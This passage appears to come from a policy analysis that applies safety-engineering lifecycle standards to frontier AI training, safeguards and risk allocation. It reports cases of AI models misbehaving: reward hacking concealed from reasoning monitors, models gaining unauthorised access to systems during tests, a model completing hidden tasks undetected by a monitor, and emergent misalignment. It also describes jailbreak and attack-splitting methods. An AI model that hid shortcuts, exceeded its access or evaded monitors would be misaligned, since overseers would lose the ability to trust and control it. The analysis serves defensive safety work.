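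The poisoning results also suggest that, when a developer writes the requirements, a limit on the number of documents from any untrusted source would make more sense than a limit on the percentage of poisoned text. Suppose the developer allows poisoned text to make up no more than 0.0001% of the tokens. With documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, that permits about 155 poisoned documents in a dataset of 260 billion tokens, fewer than the 250 that worked, but about 13,000 in a dataset of 22 trillion tokens.

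Developers can't yet set a similar limit for dangerous knowledge. If a collection contains 50,000 papers on nerve agents and a filter catches 99%, 500 remain. O'Brien and colleagues' results don't establish whether a model would learn anything useful to an attacker from those 500, so developers would have to rely on judgement to set a target for the filter, much as IEC 61508's reliability figures for software rest on judgement.

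A data phase also can't finish before pretraining, because developers add data during later training and reinforcement learning produces data as it runs. Each new dataset or environment would need its own approval before use, and a change to an approved one would need an impact analysis.

Even with filtering, a model would still need protections after release, because it can use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this ability to control access to such information. A company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model without sensitive biology, then let only trusted researchers connect it to a database containing that knowledge.

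## Pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning as separate stages

A frontier developer trains a model in several steps over months, and each step has its own data and purpose. The AI lifecycles put all of these steps in one stage.

### One stage for all training

The OECD's current wording is "build models and/or adapt existing models to specific tasks", and NIST has a single "build and use model" stage. ISO/IEC 22989 combines even training and design. In ISO/IEC 5338's outline for machine learning, the phrase "(re)train and tune model" covers pretraining, post-training and a bank's fine-tuning. The outline assigns that line to two processes, implementation and maintenance, but doesn't divide it further. The next line is testing the model before deployment. A developer could set entry and exit criteria for each training step, but the outline doesn't require any.

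ISO and IEC may add detail by amending ISO/IEC 23053. The draft amendment to *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025) covers generative AI and is due for publication in March 2027, on the same timetable as the amendment to 22989. The free preview contains only the front matter, so it does not show whether the amendment separates pretraining from fine-tuning. The catalogue lists the draft at five pages, which leaves little room for detailed requirements on each step. ISO/IEC also registered a second amendment in October 2025 without stating its subject.

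The contents of these amendments matter for 5338, which cites 12207 and 22989 by year but 23053 without one. The latest edition of 23053 therefore applies, including any amendments. If ISO and IEC add separate training steps to 23053, those steps will become part of the framework behind 5338 without anyone revising 5338.

### Olmo 3, step by step

Frontier companies publish little about their training, but some smaller developers publish almost everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. They released the data, code and intermediate versions from every step. The larger size has 32 billion parameters, and the version that reasons at length before answering, Olmo 3 Think, went through six steps:

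| Step | Data | Purpose | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens from a broad mix, including academic papers | General knowledge | Small trial models, used to choose the data | About 45 days |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs | Maths, code and answering questions | Quick tests of each data source, then tests of the whole mix | About 1.5 days |
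| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including long scientific papers | Handling up to 65,000 tokens at once | Evaluation before post-training | About 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples with long written reasoning | Reasoning step by step | Comparison of several runs | About 9 days for all three post-training steps |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | Better reasoning than the examples alone produce | Comparison of several runs | |
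| Reinforcement learning | Tasks in maths, code, following instructions and chat | Further gains on hard tasks | Comparison of several runs | |

The whole sequence took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million.

Ettinger and colleagues made many decisions before the expensive training run by training small models on different data. Small models often score no better than chance on hard tasks, so a good dataset and a bad one can look the same. To tell them apart, the team averaged scores over groups of similar tasks, found substitute measures that work at small scale, and enlarged or dropped noisy tests. During mid-training, they also tested whether a candidate data mix produced a model that would respond well to post-training. Each step therefore had its own check, but the checks on the base model measured capability, so they would help a developer notice that a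 model had become worse at maths but not that it had learned too much about nerve agents.

The lifecycles would place this work as follows:

| Work | OECD | NIST | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO/IEC 5338 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial models | Build or adapt | Build and use | Design and development | Train and tune | Before the lifecycle |
| Pretraining | Build or adapt | Build and use | Design and development | Train and tune | Start of the lifecycle |
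| Mid-training and long-context extension | Build or adapt | Build and use | Design and development | Train and tune | Same lifecycle |
| The three post-training steps | Build or adapt | Build and use | Design and development | Train and tune | Same lifecycle |
| Tests between steps | Test and evaluate | Verify and validate | Verification and validation | Verification | Same lifecycle |
| A bank's later fine-tuning | Build or adapt | Build and use | Design and development of the bank's system | Train and tune | Modification |

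A lifecycle with a single training stage also hides that several models can come from one base model. The Olmo team turned its base model into a version that gives short direct answers, an experimental version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and Think. If someone found poisoned documents in the pretraining data, the team would have to check all three, but a fault in the tasks for the experimental version would affect only that version. The team can work this out from the published records, but could not do so from a record that listed only "model built".

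The team later continued the reinforcement learning and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which performed better. A developer can therefore produce a more capable model by extending one post-training step, long after pretraining has ended.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

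In the comparison models, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on flawed code that the user had requested for teaching a security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harmed the person it was helping.

Later work suggests that the model's condition before fine-tuning matters too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. For one of the fine-tuning tasks, none of the alternative learning schedules tested produced a strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.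 A company that fine-tunes a model may therefore be unable to avoid the problem by adjusting the training settings, and may need information about the model it received.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its old programs, which contain many careless security flaws. The bank tests whether the new model writes code in the house style, and it does. Testing after retraining and before deployment follows the order in ISO/IEC 5338's outline, but the bank has tested only what it meant to change. If the model now gives a harmful answer to 1% of unrelated questions, the bank would have to ask about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

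Emergent misalignment is therefore a strong argument for repeating broad safety tests after every round of training, but a weaker one for dividing training into separate stages, because a standard could require those tests and still treat all training as one stage. The stronger argument for dividing it is that tests of the finished model can miss some faults.

### A penalty on the wrong text

During reinforcement learning, a model may learn shortcuts to a high score, such as deleting failing tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor that text partly to catch reward hacking.

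Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not form part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

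If actual shortcuts rose as much as the signs did, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen them fall from about 89 to 80 and thought that the penalty was working.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was hidden, and the amount of discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, although a small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

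This fault is much easier to find during reinforcement learning than afterwards. Engineers can inspect which text the penalty applies to, compare the model before and after the step, and rerun part of the training without the mistake. Someone who receives only the finished model sees that it rarely mentions shortcuts, which could mean that it rarely takes them. The fault also weakens any monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of shortcuts, which another team may have designed as a safeguard. A requirement not to penalize the reasoning makes sense for reinforcement learning but has no equivalent in pretraining, so a general requirement for "training" would probably leave it out.

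### What training compute measures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gives a further reason to separate the stages. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text, so lower is better.

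Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not measure reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

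A limit on pretraining alone could also shift work to another stage. According to oaoage, Anthropic warns that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Developers could also change the measured loss by reorganising their training or changing the test format.

Training compute is a broader measure because the EU adds up the compute from all the steps. But every operation counts equally toward the total. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and adds 5 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning. The total, 9.5 × 10²⁴, is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk, even if the reinforcement learning made the model far better at hacking.

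Kaplan also says that better algorithms have contributed more than added compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's threshold could still cover them, but a threshold ten times higher would have missed them. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so outsiders can't easily tell which models a threshold covers.

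Fixed thresholds will become less reliable if this continues. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ the year after, well below the EU's threshold. The model would be just as dangerous, and more companies could afford to train it.

Compute remains useful for deciding when duties begin, because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But if a duty is meant to depend on a model's abilities, the model also needs to be tested after each step that could increase them. The EU Code's trigger points allow for such tests, though the developer chooses where to set those points.

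### The case for leaving methods out

Standards committees have good reason not to name training steps, because the steps can change faster than a standard can be amended. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, went through pretraining, a late phase of specialised data, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. By December 2025, Olmo 3 had added the long-context step, and its experimental version had skipped two of the others. A standard listing the OLMo 2 steps would have gone out of date within a year. For the amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, the period from the end of voting to planned publication alone is sixteen months.

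The boundaries between steps are also unclear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and examples of reasoning into mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. Kaplan calls reinforcement learning the second stage of training, while the Olmo team counts two major stages and divides them into smaller ones. If a standard imposed strict requirements on "post-training", a company could avoid them by moving some of the work into "mid-training". A bank that trains a small fraud detector in an afternoon would also gain little from documenting six separate phases.

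These objections to a fixed list are convincing, but a standard could define training phases without naming any method. A new phase would begin whenever the developer changes the kind of data, the training objective or the organisation responsible. By that rule, OLMo 2 had five phases, Olmo 3 Think had six and the fraud detector has one. A company could not avoid a new phase by moving reinforcement learning into mid-training, because the objective would still change. IEC 61508 sets a precedent by letting companies replace its lifecycle with another that meets the same objectives.

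Applying the rule would take some judgement, because developers adjust their data mixtures constantly and starting a new phase for every adjustment would be unworkable. A company could also describe a large change as a small one, just as a factory can play down a modification to its reactor. An independent reviewer would therefore have to be able to challenge the company's decisions about which changes start a new phase.

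### What each step would need

To count as a phase in the sense of IEC 61508, a training step would need at least an input, a requirement, a check and an owner. These might look as follows for a frontier model:

| Step | Input | Requirement | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Approved dataset and preliminary hazard analysis | No useful knowledge of excluded subjects | Knowledge tests at points fixed in advance | Head of pretraining |
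| Mid-training | Pretrained model, its test results and the new data | Excluded subjects stay out | The same knowledge tests, plus tests of new abilities | Head of pretraining |
| Training on examples and preferences | Model from the previous step and approved examples | Refusal of listed requests in every supported language | Broad behaviour tests before and after | Head of post-training |
| Reinforcement learning | Model, tasks and scoring programs | No reward or penalty for the written reasoning | Search for shortcuts in the solutions themselves; capability tests | Head of reinforcement learning |
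| Fine-tuning by a customer | Released model, its test results and the customer's data | No loss of the original safeguards | The developer's broad tests, repeated | The customer |

The developer would write the requirement and choose the check before starting each step, and would begin the next step only after getting the result. Otherwise, the table would only describe work that many developers already do. The check also has to suit the step. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet learned to behave like an assistant, so evaluators would learn little from testing its refusals, but they can already test what it knows.

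The extra work need not be excessive. The Olmo team ran each post-training step several times with different settings, but only the version that moves on to the next step needs a full safety test. The team already evaluated its models after mid-training and after the long-context extension, so safety tests could be added at those points.

The checks on reinforcement learning may improve as researchers learn why unwanted behaviour becomes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. If the method works on frontier models, a developer could find the source of a problem during training, instead of only measuring how often the model misbehaves at the end.

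The owner needs the authority to stop the step. Companies can already stop reinforcement learning. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions while pursuing a narrow task. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then temporarily halted reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done earlier. Both companies acted after something had gone wrong. If the step had a requirement and a check, the owner would also have grounds to stop it after a bad test result.

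Responsibility is hardest to assign when customers do the fine-tuning. A bank that fine-tunes a model knows its own data, but it didn't train the original model and may have no staff who can test for broad misalignment. It can repeat the developer's tests only if the developer supplies the test questions and its own results with the model.

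## Dividing safety requirements between model, safeguards and outside measures

Even with a requirement for each training step, a developer has to decide how much of the total protection must come from training. In IEC 61508, this decision is part of the allocation phase, where the reactor team, for example, divides the risk reduction between the relief valve and the trip. To do the same, a frontier developer would need a tolerable level of risk, a failure rate for each protection, and good reason to think that the protections fail independently.

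### Three groups of measures

The available protections fall into three groups. The first includes the model's trained behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon, and gaps in its knowledge where the developer filtered a subject out of the training data. The second is system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block requests. The third lies outside the developer's product. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous virus, and a software company can patch a flaw before an attacker uses it. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar division but treat training data as a separate level.

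Outside measures resemble those in phase 11 of IEC 61508, which covers protections other than the electronic systems. They work no matter which model an attacker uses, but the developer doesn't control them.

Some measures are hard to classify as part of the model or as a safeguard. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, is outside the weights but works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful test requests without a system prompt and 99.53% with the prompt from Anthropic's chatbot. The failure rate fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%, under fairly strict grading and without the classifiers that Anthropic uses in production. Despite this large improvement, the developer can't count the prompt as an independent layer, because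 a trick that makes the model ignore its training may make it ignore the prompt too.

A model's trained refusals are rather like the reactor's ordinary control system, because the model is the source of the hazard. That control system becomes safety-related if a company claims too much reliability for it. By the same reasoning, a developer that relies heavily on refusals should treat post-training as safety-related work and have someone independent check it.

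### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released one model under two names in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone can use it. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two. Because the trained model is the same, any difference in risk has to come from the safeguards and access rules.

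Fable's classifiers block most biology research, as well as high-risk security work such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This resembles a machine's safe state, since the request goes to a less capable model that Anthropic has already released.

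The previous version, Fable 5.1, also fell back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired so consistently during capability tests that Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable gave attackers no advantage over the older model. But the requests in capability tests aren't disguised, so this conclusion also depends on how well the classifiers catch requests that attackers have disguised.

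Large business customers that haven't joined the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. The product's narrow function partly replaces the vetting used elsewhere.

As an allocation, the arrangement would look roughly like this:

| Requirement | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse plainly harmful requests | Trained behaviour | Trained behaviour |
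| Keep advanced attack skills from criminals | Classifiers, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback | Vetting, or the limits of Claude Security |
| Keep dangerous biology from weapon makers | Classifiers, with Opus 5 as the fallback | Vetting |
| Repair flaws that attackers could exploit | Software companies | Software companies |
| Stop people from obtaining dangerous DNA | DNA suppliers | DNA suppliers |

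The last two rows name organisations that could meet the requirement, whether or not they have agreed to.

When Anthropic relaxes a classifier for Mythos users, vetting has to replace the lost protection. Suppose Fable's classifiers stop 99 of every 100 criminals who try to misuse it. If Mythos attracted the same criminals but had no classifiers for that kind of misuse, vetting would have to turn away 99 of every 100 to give the same protection. Vetting also fails in different ways, because it checks an organisation rather than each request. It could miss a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

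Giving defenders access to Mythos can also strengthen the outside measures. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer who says the company has used successive Claude models all year to make Firefox more secure, and that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery figures, so the earlier rounds had left many bugs to find. Each patch protects Firefox users against attackers using any company's model.

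### How well the safeguards perform

Anthropic's current safeguards developed from its constitutional classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated the training examples from written rules about what to allow and what to block, then tested the classifiers on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The share of jailbreak attempts that the model did not refuse fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them, a reduction of at least seventeenfold. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

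In an earlier test, outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a stricter prototype. One appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. The cause was an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. IEC 61508 places validation after installation to catch faults of this kind.

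Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the system's extra computation to 3.5% of the previous generation's by using two steps. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier for a closer look. In a one-month trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation.

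No tester found a universal jailbreak for this final version. But experts working outside the bounty programme had found some for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% affects many innocent people. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, 100 of them from people planning serious harm. At that rate, the safeguard blocks 50,000 requests a day. Even if it catches all 100 dangerous ones, 499 of every 500 blocked requests come from other people, perhaps including a doctor or a security engineer with urgent work.

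Developers therefore have good reason to loosen safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 across all subjects. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before, according to Pogorelec. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because blocks also fall when a classifier misses more attacks. Only a new round of test attacks can show whether the protection has changed.

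### Shared failures

If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, both miss 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that layered defences rely on this multiplication, and that it needs correcting when the layers aren't independent.

Reliability engineers often make the correction with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect both protections at once. If a tenth of failures are shared, the chance that both safeguards miss an attack is:

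0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7%, nearly three times the original estimate. The consequences depend on how often the protections are needed. A reactor that is over-pressured once every two years would have an accident about once in 285 years. A person at a keyboard might try to get past a model's safeguards 100 times in an afternoon. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about half. With fully independent safeguards, it would be 22%.

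Assuming that the safeguards share only a tenth of their failures may be optimistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defensive layers around one open-weight model. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of layers that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. A coefficient of zero means no correlation, and one means that two equally reliable layers always fail together. At a correlation of 0.30, our two safeguards together would let through 1.7% of attacks, rising to 3.8% at 0.75.

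Nearly all the correlations disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests that two safeguards can fail together without sharing a specific flaw, because some attacks are hard for both to stop. The researchers could not determine whether the layers also failed through a shared mechanism.

Layers are still worth having, since missing 1.7% of attacks is better than missing 5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for several protections over one extremely dependable technique because no single technique guarantees enough safety. But the developer has to measure how the layers fail together and can't work it out from tests of each layer alone.

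A second safeguard from another company may help less than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

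Choosing a different kind of safeguard looks more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgements of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Together, the probe and classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. A developer could use such measurements to decide which safeguards to combine, but would have to repeat them after retraining the model because the probe reads that model's internal activity.

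### Attackers who choose their inputs

Unlike the pressure in a reactor, an attacker looks for the weakest protection. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each of two safeguards misses 41% of the hard attacks and 1% of the easy ones, or 5% overall. On a random mixture of attacks, both safeguards fail 1.7% of the time. An attacker who has learned which attacks are hard sends only those and gets past both safeguards 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41). The developer therefore can't tell from a failure rate measured on random attacks how the same safeguards will perform against this attacker.

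Whoever finds a successful attack can also use it again and publish it. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but that doesn't mean an attacker will succeed only once in that many attempts. In this respect, a jailbreak is like a systematic software fault, for which engineers generally can't calculate a probability.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. A jailbreak then prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that Anthropic could repair a known weakness, but it is little evidence of how well the safeguards would resist a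 new technique.

Some attacks succeed without any classifier making a mistake. According to Anthropic's system card, Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers divided an attack into small educational or defensive requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one, but a less capable model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable.

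Even a perfect classifier would have allowed those individual requests, so lowering its failure rate wouldn't help. Anthropic would have to change the rules or look for patterns across a series of requests. Patching the flaw would protect the target in either case.

A better requirement for deliberate misuse would specify the attacker's resources. Anthropic has an automated test in which an AI attacker can make 400 calls to the guarded model, learns when a request has been blocked, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. A developer could require that such an attacker fail on a fixed list of tasks, or that a skilled team find no universal jailbreak in 500 hours. This would be closer to what the safeguard has to withstand, though it wouldn't give a yearly probability of harm.

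Limiting the number of attempts is another safeguard. If each attempt has a 0.7% chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If a monitor closes the account after ten attempts, that chance falls to about 7%. The attacker can open more accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the company checks identities.

The model itself can also be the attacker. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 tried to complete a hidden task undetected by a monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, which is also an Anthropic model. It succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that AI judges favour models that resemble them, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model and a related monitor will fail independently.

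Allocation works much better for ordinary accidents, because nobody is choosing requests to defeat the protections. The bank that needs a hundredfold cut in wrong deletions of its payroll records could combine a confirmation step that prevents nine in ten of them with a backup that recovers nine in ten of the files still lost. It would still have to check that the same fault can't disable both.

### Allocation without numbers

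A safety engineer could reply that allocation is useful even with poor numbers, because it specifies who must deliver what. A written allocation for Fable would name the team responsible for the classifiers, the people who vet Mythos applicants, and the outside organisations whose work the safety argument depends on.

A written allocation would also make changes easier to manage. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks, it would have shown which other measures had to compensate for any lost protection. If one of those was DNA screening, someone would have had to ask whether the suppliers knew that Anthropic was relying on them. An empty row in the table would show before release that a requirement had not been assigned to any measure.

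This is a good reason to do the exercise, but it doesn't show that the measures are sufficient, because three weak protections can each have a responsible owner. A developer also can't impose duties on organisations outside its control. The owner of a reactor can buy a relief valve and test it, whereas Anthropic can't require every DNA supplier to screen its customers. Anthropic should therefore credit outside measures only when it has evidence that they work, such as the results of test orders.

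Developers could add a rule that, for each severe form of misuse, at least two measures from different groups must each be able to stop a realistic attack alone. Applying the rule wouldn't require failure rates, and testers could check it by switching off one group at a time. Anthropic already does part of this when it tests the model's refusals without the production classifiers. The check would reveal when an apparently layered defence depends on a single measure, though passing it wouldn't prove that the remaining risk is tolerable.

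### What open weights remove

A company that publishes a model's weights loses most of the safeguards. Whoever runs the model can remove the classifiers, monitoring and system prompt, and no longer has to pass any vetting. The company can't redirect dangerous requests to an older model. It also can't repair a safeguard after a jailbreak, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in June, because the model is running on other people's computers.

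Trained refusals remain in the published weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data is harder, as O'Brien and colleagues found.

Suppose a developer needs a thousandfold reduction in risk and gets a tenfold reduction from each of the three groups. If it publishes the weights and users remove both the safeguards and the refusals, the outside measures have to provide the full thousandfold reduction. For biology, filtering the training data might provide part of it. For hacking, where filtering is harder, software companies and the people who install their patches would probably have to provide most of it.

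The split between Fable and Mythos would also disappear if the weights were published or stolen, because the two have the same underlying model. Anyone who had the weights of one would have the other. Every system-level safeguard therefore depends on the security of the weights, and a single theft could defeat them all.
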